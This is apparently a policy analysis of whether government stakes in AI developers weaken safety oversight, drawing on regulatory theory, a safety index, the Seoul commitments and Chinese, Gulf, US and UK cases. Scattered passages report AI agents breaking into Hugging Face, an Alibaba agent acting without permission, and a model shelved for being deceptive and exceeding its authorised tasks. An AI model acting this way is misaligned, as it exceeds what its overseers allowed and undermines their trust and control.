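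The most serious harms may be rare and very large. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model's release only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats these numbers as a licence to kill up to 50 people, but they could also be a threshold for using an exceptional power. Either way, regulators would have to act on a forecast, before anyone had died. Large dangers should make officials stricter even with a state-backed developer, but only once tests have convinced them that the dangers are real. Otherwise officials could stay lenient until the first disaster, as happened with the connected Chinese companies.

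Governments are customers of AI developers as well as their regulators, and armed forces are among the most important users. Regulators sometimes depend on the services of the bodies they regulate, and Konisky and Teodoro remark that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. If military planning relied on one developer's models, an order to withdraw them would disrupt the government's own forces. This would give regulators a strong reason to be lenient, but the government would depend on the models just as much if it owned no shares in the developer. A military customer can also object to a developer's safety restrictions, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic's.

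Secrecy would make leniency more likely and harder to detect. Bizet (2017) studied safety incidents at French nuclear stations and found that monitoring by local bodies made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but had no effect on how carefully they ran the plants. The number of reported incidents therefore depends partly on monitoring. A secret government AI project would have no local monitors, so it might report few incidents and look safe. Secrecy would not necessarily keep the project's work from rivals, either. Hatz describes research on how Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, which was largely hidden from the public and Congress.

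When states compete over AI, each has more to lose from a delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would shorten the time for work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and draw money away from safety research. Some people think their government should aim above all to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that this view gives a government reason to avoid rules that would slow its own developers. That reason would apply to private developers too, but probably most to one that the government had bought in order to win. One advantage of state ownership here is that a government could promise a rival that it would pause a laboratory it controlled, and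 could keep the promise without a new law.

None of the six differences removes the causes of leniency, so the fourth premise looks sound. But the shortage of expert inspectors and the government's dependence on the models would also weaken enforcement against private developers. The enforcement gap between state-backed and private developers could therefore be smaller than in older industries, even if enforcement is weaker overall.

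### One developer under three owners

The AI developer from the earlier example could face the same choice under different owners. Waiting three months to fix a fault costs $10 billion. Releasing the model now carries a 5% chance of an accident that costs the developer $40 billion and does another $300 billion of damage to outsiders. The owner can be private investors, the government, or private investors alongside a public fund that holds 5% and never votes.

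| Who decides | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of releasing now | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private investors | $10 billion | $2 billion | Release |
| Government, counting all the damage | $10 billion | $17 billion | Wait |
| Government, counting only the half that falls at home | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | Release |
| Private investors, with a passive public fund | $10 billion | $2 billion | Release |

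The strongest argument for public ownership is that the government is the only owner that might wait. But it decides not to wait if half the victims live abroad and it ignores them. The passive fund has no say, so it does not affect the developer's choice.

An inspector who can order a delay would have an easy decision if all the owners were private, since the release would do $15 billion of expected damage to outsiders to save the company $10 billion. The public fund's stake hardly changes this, because the fund would bear only $0.5 billion of the cost of waiting. If the inspector were lenient with the company, the more likely reason would be that a minister had negotiated the stake and didn't want it to lose value.

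A government owner is the most likely of the three to be careful, but it is also the hardest for an inspector to stop once it has decided to release. An order to wait would overrule a minister, and people harmed abroad cannot vote there in support of the inspector.

### A week before a rival's release

Suppose a regulator discovers that a new model can break into the computers that control power stations. The developer wants to release it now, and a foreign company will release a similarly capable model in a week. The regulator could delay the domestic model for three months.

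In Konisky and Teodoro's theory, the regulator acts if *T* > *c* + *qT*, where *T* is the harm from doing nothing, *c* is the cost of acting, and *q* is the chance that politicians overturn the order. Suppose *T* is 10, *c* is 3, and *q* is 10% for a private developer and 40% for a state-backed one. If criminals could soon use a foreign model instead, holding back the domestic one would prevent less damage, so suppose *T* then falls to 4.

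| | Private developer | State-backed developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rival release (harm of 10) | Total cost 4: hold | Total cost 7: hold |
| Rival release in a week (harm of 4) | Total cost 3.4: hold | Total cost 4.6: no hold |

In this example, the regulator acts when there is only state backing or only a rival, but not when there are both. Other numbers would give other results, but the possibility matters because most of the historical evidence comes from industries that were not in a race with foreign competitors. A regulator that acted against a state-owned railway might not act against a state-owned AI developer in the week before a Chinese rival's release.

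The regulator would also have to decide whether to believe that the foreign model is equally dangerous. A week is too short to find out, and the developer's friends in government would have a strong incentive to say it is. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous in their modelling. In the same model, spending more on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

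The developer has better options than a full release or a three-month hold. It could give the model to power companies first and use the week to help them repair the flaws the model finds. Ordering this is probably the most useful thing a state owner could do in this situation, and it could do so in an afternoon, but a regulator with emergency powers could also order it.

### Stakes, firewalls and national projects

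The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes even a small public stake. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it says that major technological revolutions eventually bring calls for political control, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. In a later article, it blames the German state's holding in Deutsche Telekom for slow broadband, and political interference at Airbus for a crisis that put the A380 airliner more than two years behind schedule. When Airbus had to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose them.

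These cases mostly involve lost time and money. R Street says that AI developers need speed and a tolerance for risk, and that public ownership suppresses both. Someone worried about dangerous models might see that as a reason to support public ownership.

The Deutsche Telekom case supports R Street's argument better than slow broadband does. In 2007, when the German state and its development bank held nearly a third of the company's shares, a German law exempted new telecommunications markets from normal regulation. The exemption mainly benefited Deutsche Telekom's new high-speed network, and the European Union's highest court ruled against it in 2009. The case involved economic regulation rather than safety regulation, but a government did relax the rules for a company it partly owned, and an outside court had to stop it.

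R Street also worries that a government shareholder could influence the answers AI models give. That is a good reason to keep ministers from voting the government's shares, but the concern has little to do with accidents.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) defends a public stake that gives ministers no control. A separate fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes, and the company would get no bailout, no preference in government contracts and no relief from safety rules. This has some precedent. Scenarica notes that the Treasury deliberately made the bank stakes it took in the 2008 crisis temporary and largely non-voting.

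Kalash's firewalls would remove much of the conflict of interest, but also the main safety benefit of ownership, because a fund without votes can't stop a training run. Kalash also suggests that companies place their safety documents in escrow, so that the government could get them if a company failed. Escrow would help an overseer, and the government could require it without buying a stake.

Others doubt that a stake could be so harmless. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argued in The Wire China that a government with shares in an AI company may "think twice" about acting against it, and may have to rescue it. Zhang also thinks that China uses its state investments to coordinate suppliers, for example by encouraging DeepSeek to adapt its models to Chinese chips, and that Americans misread these investments as mere support for national champions. Coordinating suppliers may well be good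 industrial policy, but it does not make the models safer.

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and competition. Scenarica similarly argues that a new company with a safer design could take business from the established developers, which would give the government a financial reason to protect those developers from the competition.

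Some people want the state to take over AI companies completely. Ackerman argues that the owners are untrustworthy and that the public can't see what happens inside the companies. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026), rejects any rescue of the present owners. These are serious complaints about private ownership, but they don't show that the government would be more careful or more open. The US government owned nuclear weapons plants, and the public didn't hear about 30 serious reactor incidents at one of them until 1988.

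The usual safety argument for a single national project is that it would have no domestic competitors to race against and could protect its models from spies better than a company could. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) agrees that a national project would be the most secure option, but prefers a US-led partnership with allies. It expects the partnership to be safer because several governments would share the decisions, and less hurried because it would have a clearer lead over its adversaries.

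Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical of centralising. A single project might prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the models. If Washington had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing it would also be politically harder. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and little would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it. A later Forethought note tentatively favours an international project.

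*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with light regulation of private companies. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that building superhuman AI soon would probably cause human extinction.

| Danger | National project | Light regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
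| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in | High | Medium |

By Barnett and Scher's ratings, a national project would help only with misuse. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Barnett and Scher favour a third option, in which countries work together to build the means to halt AI development.

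In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out what a government project would need, without taking a side on whether to centralise. Congress would give a board of experts the legal power to refuse new training runs. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could challenge decisions anonymously. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could have helped OpenAI when its security tool raised the alert in June 2026.

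A government that bought a company would still have to build these safeguards, and it might not if it were in a hurry. The claim that a national project would protect models better from theft is more convincing than the claim that it would be more cautious, because companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state on their own. But Forethought points out that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several private companies.

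### Predictions to check

In an interview reported on 1 October 2026, President Trump said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In July, Scenarica put the chance that no shares would change hands over the following year at 43%. It gave 31% to a deal with one or two companies, 14% to a fund created by Congress and 12% to a tax instead. It expected an early sign of a deal, such as published terms, by the end of September. None appeared, so a deal now looks less likely than it did in July.

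The percentages below are rough judgments. The third prediction tests the argument from history most directly. A formal order against a partly state-owned developer, issued before any accident, would be strong evidence against that argument.

- On 30 June 2027, the US government will own no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic (85%).
- If it buys shares in either company by the end of 2028, the published terms will not let it stop a training run (85%).
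- In the year after any such purchase, if Washington delays one of that company's models, it will do so by request or agreement rather than by formal order (80%).
- By the end of 2027, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, will not have published a report of a serious safety failure in a named Mistral model (85%).
- If a serious incident at a majority state-owned AI developer becomes public by the end of 2028, someone outside the developer will have disclosed it first (70%).

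## How state-backed AI developers have been overseen so far

Several governments already own part of a domestic AI developer, so there is some direct evidence to add to the evidence from railways and reactors. These developers publish much less about safety than the leading American companies, and their governments have seldom punished them publicly. It is less clear whether state ownership is the reason.

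Conflict between a state's roles as investor and regulator is a worry mainly when a public body has invested in a developer from its own country. Such developers include Mistral, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, Saudi Arabia's Humain and probably DeepSeek. Foreign state funds have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but those funds don't belong to the government that regulates the companies.

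### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

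| Developer | Known investment by its own government | Index score | Published safety framework | Published tests for dangerous capabilities | Outside testing before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | None | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | None | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Funds owned by Chinese cities | 0.88 | No | No | No |
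| Alibaba Cloud | Small stakes in sister companies | 0.87 | No | No | None reported |
| xAI | None | 0.65 | Yes | Some | None reported |
| DeepSeek | Reported but unconfirmed | 0.47 | No | No | None reported |
| Mistral | Minority stake | 0.33 | No | No | None reported |

The five American companies average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. But xAI, Elon Musk's company, scores about the same as those four do on average, and it has no known investment from the US government.

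The index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary schemes, most of them Western. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether its leaders signed a statement organised by the institute calling for a ban on superintelligence. These two should have favoured Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign.

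A good score also does not guarantee good conduct. OpenAI came second, and about five weeks after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, its agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The reviewers had already noticed a related weakness and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use began, rather than afterwards.

The gap between the two groups is narrower in the index's assessment of how models behave than in its assessment of documents. The index includes results from AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 tests that measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 94%, the best of the eight models with results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93%, and Alibaba's Qwen and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 86%. Mistral's model scored 40%, by far the worst.

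Chinese law makes developers train their models to refuse many kinds of content, which may explain some of this. But a model that politely refuses to write a phishing email could still be capable of breaking into a server, and only the American companies in the index published tests for that as part of a safety assessment. (Z.ai did publish a score for finding software flaws, but as a measure of ability.)

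### The promises made at Seoul

The nearest thing to a common safety standard across these countries is a set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government listed Mistral, Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

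Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies, and a list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes G42 among them. Mistral, Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing when METR compiled the list, nor had three private companies (Inflection, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM and Samsung had published something less than a full framework. The list is undated, but the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026. Mistral therefore missed the deadline it agreed to at Seoul by more than a year.

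On this count, one of the four state-backed signatories kept the promise, compared with 11 of the other 16. This is only weak evidence against state backing because the sample is so small. Even if ownership made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the four published a framework. The result also depends on which companies count as state-backed. South Korea's public pension fund is the largest shareholder in Naver, a Korean internet company that did publish a framework. If Naver is counted as state-backed, two of the five state-backed signatories kept the promise.

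Of the two Abu Dhabi signatories, only G42 published a framework. Microsoft is a shareholder in G42, which also needs American permission to buy advanced chips. The other signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs entirely to the emirate. G42 had more foreign partners to reassure, which could explain the difference better than anything Abu Dhabi's government wanted, though two organisations are too few to establish this.

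Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments, so a company that breaks them risks only embarrassment. That risk seemed to have little effect on Zhipu. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control but preferred not to release it because its models had not yet reached that level.

### Test results and incidents

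Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results for particular models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by release.

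The count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Chinese companies release many small variants of the same model, and nobody would expect a full safety report for each. It also includes no American companies for comparison, and developers may have tested models privately. Still, nine results at launch in almost six years is very few.

Incident disclosure is harder to compare because the rules differ on who should be told. Chinese providers have to report illegal content and misuse to the authorities, so officials may know of incidents that the public does not. The Future of Life Institute found no reporting commitment or public incident reports from Mistral or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although it regularly publishes reports on how criminals and governments misuse its models.

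A company with a poor disclosure record can still disclose a particular failure. Alibaba disclosed that an AI agent had acted without permission, and the index's reviewers thought the company handled the problem properly. By contrast, OpenAI, which ranked second in the index, spoke publicly about the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had.

### Releases held back

No state-backed developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because it was unsafe. Private developers have done so at least twice in recent months.

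In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

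Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It may not achieve much by itself, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

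These decisions count against the simplest argument for public ownership, that a company with investors to please is under too much pressure to wait. They are weaker evidence that private ownership makes developers careful. OpenAI acted two months after a humiliating breach, and both companies set their own standards and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

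The American government has also delayed the release of private companies' models. At its request, GPT-5.6 was withheld from the public until 9 July, about two weeks after the first preview, while officials assessed what the model could do (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

DeepSeek's best-known delay came after it failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use instead of Nvidia's, according to an August 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. If the report is right, the state was willing to let a favoured developer lose months, but to help the domestic chip industry rather than for safety. A state-backed developer might also delay a model for safety without telling anyone, and outsiders would then see only a late release.

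### What Chinese regulators enforce

Chinese regulators mostly enforce rules on content and personal data. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a developer must file its algorithm with the authorities and pass a security assessment. It must also label AI-generated material, remove illegal content, and retrain the model if necessary. Penalties under the laws that the Future of Life Institute summarises include suspension of the service and fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover. A Chinese regulator can therefore stop a release, and has clearer legal authority to do so than any American agency.

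Whether it would do so over a dangerous capability is less clear. The institute found no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI. A national framework document discusses losing control of AI and the spread of knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons, but it is only guidance. A draft Shanghai standard lists deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but the tests it requires are mainly for whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

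Visitors to China's main AI conference in July had a similar impression. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that the authorities still focus on information security and governing content, while the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter.

CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published a benchmark in April 2024 that included questions about whether a model would seek power. By May 2025, an update covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to the newsletter ChinAI. CAICT has also found serious safety and security risks in Chinese models but, according to ChinAI, has mostly not named the models. Naming them would have put pressure on the developers without costing the state money.

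The focus of oversight may be shifting again. In July 2026, Chinese authorities began work on a new safety benchmark, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns behind it. The same month, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts expected new rules for models that anyone can download, because these were catching up with the best American ones.

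Chinese authorities have acted publicly against developers with state investors, but not over dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 a cybersecurity centre under the police ministry named Z.ai's chatbot among 35 apps that had collected personal data improperly. The list also included Moonshot's Kimi, so Z.ai's funding from city governments did not obviously earn it favourable treatment. Being named is a mild sanction, however, and no large fine on Z.ai or DeepSeek for an unsafe model is publicly known.

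In December 2021, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about security threats. An Alibaba engineer had found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and the company had told the volunteers who maintained it without promptly telling the ministry. Reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it is normal practice in computer security. Punishing Alibaba for the delay in telling the ministry gives companies a reason to hesitate before warning foreigners about a dangerous model.

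Foreign regulators have sometimes been harsher. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, days after the company's chatbot became famous. This fits the idea that a regulator is freer to act when its government has no stake in the firm. But Italy had also blocked ChatGPT for a month in 2023, so its regulator may simply be strict.

### Who could stop a release in the Gulf

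The people who could stop a Gulf developer's release are mostly its owners. G42's safety framework assigns risk reviews to an internal board of company executives. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which is above the company, sets the emirate's AI policy and directs its investment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both the council and G42, and the members appointed when the council began work in 2024 included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. The Technology Innovation Institute answers to another government council, whose task is to promote research.

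Saudi Arabia has a specialised agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which has published principles for the ethical use of AI. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the authority, Humain, and the Public Investment Fund, which is Humain's majority shareholder. He could surely have a model stopped, but no official in the country would be in a position to object if he wanted it released.

In both countries, the developers' owners and regulators ultimately answer to the same leaders, and neither country appears to have an independent body with the legal power to block a model. No Gulf regulator is known to have penalised one of these developers over safety, though that may only be because their models have not yet done much harm.

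The most effective outside check on Gulf developers is probably the US Commerce Department. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. It could refuse the next licence if a developer behaved recklessly, but refusal would not help with a model already trained, and the conditions are chiefly meant to keep the chips away from China. If a Gulf developer offered a model in Europe, the EU's AI Office could restrict it, but only there. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as the Technology Innovation Institute does with its Falcon models, nobody can recall all the copies.

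### The American and British evaluators

The main government evaluators in the United States and Britain are both part of departments that also invest in technology companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American developers' models before release, is part of the Commerce Department. The department also signed the deal for the government's shares in Intel and issued the export order against Anthropic in June 2026. If it also handled a stake in OpenAI, one cabinet secretary would be responsible for both the shares and the tests, and would have the power to keep a model off the market.

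Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) with the institute's help. The department also runs the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, partly by investing in them. The institute and the unit are separate teams in the same ministry, which is one of the weakest ways to separate safety work from support for the industry.

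There is no documented case of either evaluator softening or suppressing a finding to protect a government investment. That is not very reassuring, because such a conflict of interest has hardly had a chance to arise. The US government owns no shares in the frontier developers that CAISI tests. The British unit backs mostly young companies, while the institute spends much of its time on the most capable American models.

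There is some evidence that the American evaluator, CAISI, also treats foreign and domestic developers differently. It published a 21-page assessment of the abilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When it tests American models before release, the public usually learns only what the developer includes in its own report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI and the British institute sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. This can be justified, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But in September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that American AI dominates. If his department uses test results to promote American companies, it has an interest in what the tests find, even before it owns shares in any of them.

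### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026). California owns no stake in OpenAI. It sued even though the company has its headquarters there and the state collects a good deal of tax from its staff.

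The federal government had been discussing a stake in OpenAI since before the attack, and it has announced no penalty for the break-in. Both its response and California's would be expected if role conflict weakens enforcement, but there are two other possible explanations. California has an AI safety statute to enforce and the federal government does not, and California's attorney general belongs to the party that opposes the president. Either fact could explain the difference even if the possible stake had no influence. The comparison will be more informative if the federal government buys a stake and then has to respond to another incident.

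The claims in the suit are also unproven so far, and the suit came four months after the attack. Even a government with no financial interest in a developer can be slow to act.

### Country, capability and other explanations

Differences between countries are the biggest obstacle to learning about ownership from these records. All five of the index's private companies are American, and none of the companies with home-government investors is. A gap between the two groups could therefore come from American law, American investors or San Francisco's working culture rather than from ownership. Comparing companies within one country avoids this problem, and in China there was almost no gap. Z.ai, which has city investors, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, whose parent had no state equity in Cheng and Lim's figures, scored 0.87. The reviewers thought both scores largely reflected Chinese regulation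 rather than the companies' own choices.

Capability matters because a developer with a weaker model has less reason to test whether it could help to make a weapon. Mistral could offer this excuse with some grounds. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Mistral's newest model ranks behind models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on a general index. But its best result was on a cyber test, and cyber is one of the areas where a safety report would be most useful. The excuse is weaker for Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 when working as an agent, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

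Several people told the Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Unlike writing a safety framework, which takes hardly any computing power, running a serious set of tests can be expensive.

Most of the state-backed developers also publish their models' weights, which makes safeguards easier to remove and monitoring almost impossible. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in a new tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. If state-backed developers look less safe partly because they favour open weights, the cause could be their business strategy, since giving a model away is a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users. Openness also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can test an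 open model without permission.

The companies' age is only a partial explanation. Mistral and DeepSeek were founded in 2023 and Humain in 2025, so they have had little time to build safety teams, but Z.ai was founded in 2019, two years before Anthropic.

Finally, the index covers only nine companies, and it leaves out every Gulf developer, Singapore's public research programmes and any developer that a state wholly owns. With so few companies, counting Alibaba or Naver differently can noticeably change the result.

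These records have too many other possible explanations to show that a state shareholder makes a developer less careful, but they do show that having one doesn't guarantee openness. France, China and Abu Dhabi each have a developer that signed the Seoul commitments and took public money but published no safety framework. Any of those governments could have made publication a condition of its investment.

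Better evidence would come from a developer that changed owners while its country and regulator stayed the same. If the state AI fund's reported purchase of shares in DeepSeek is confirmed, researchers could compare what the company published before and after the purchase, using Chinese developers that had no such investor as a control group.
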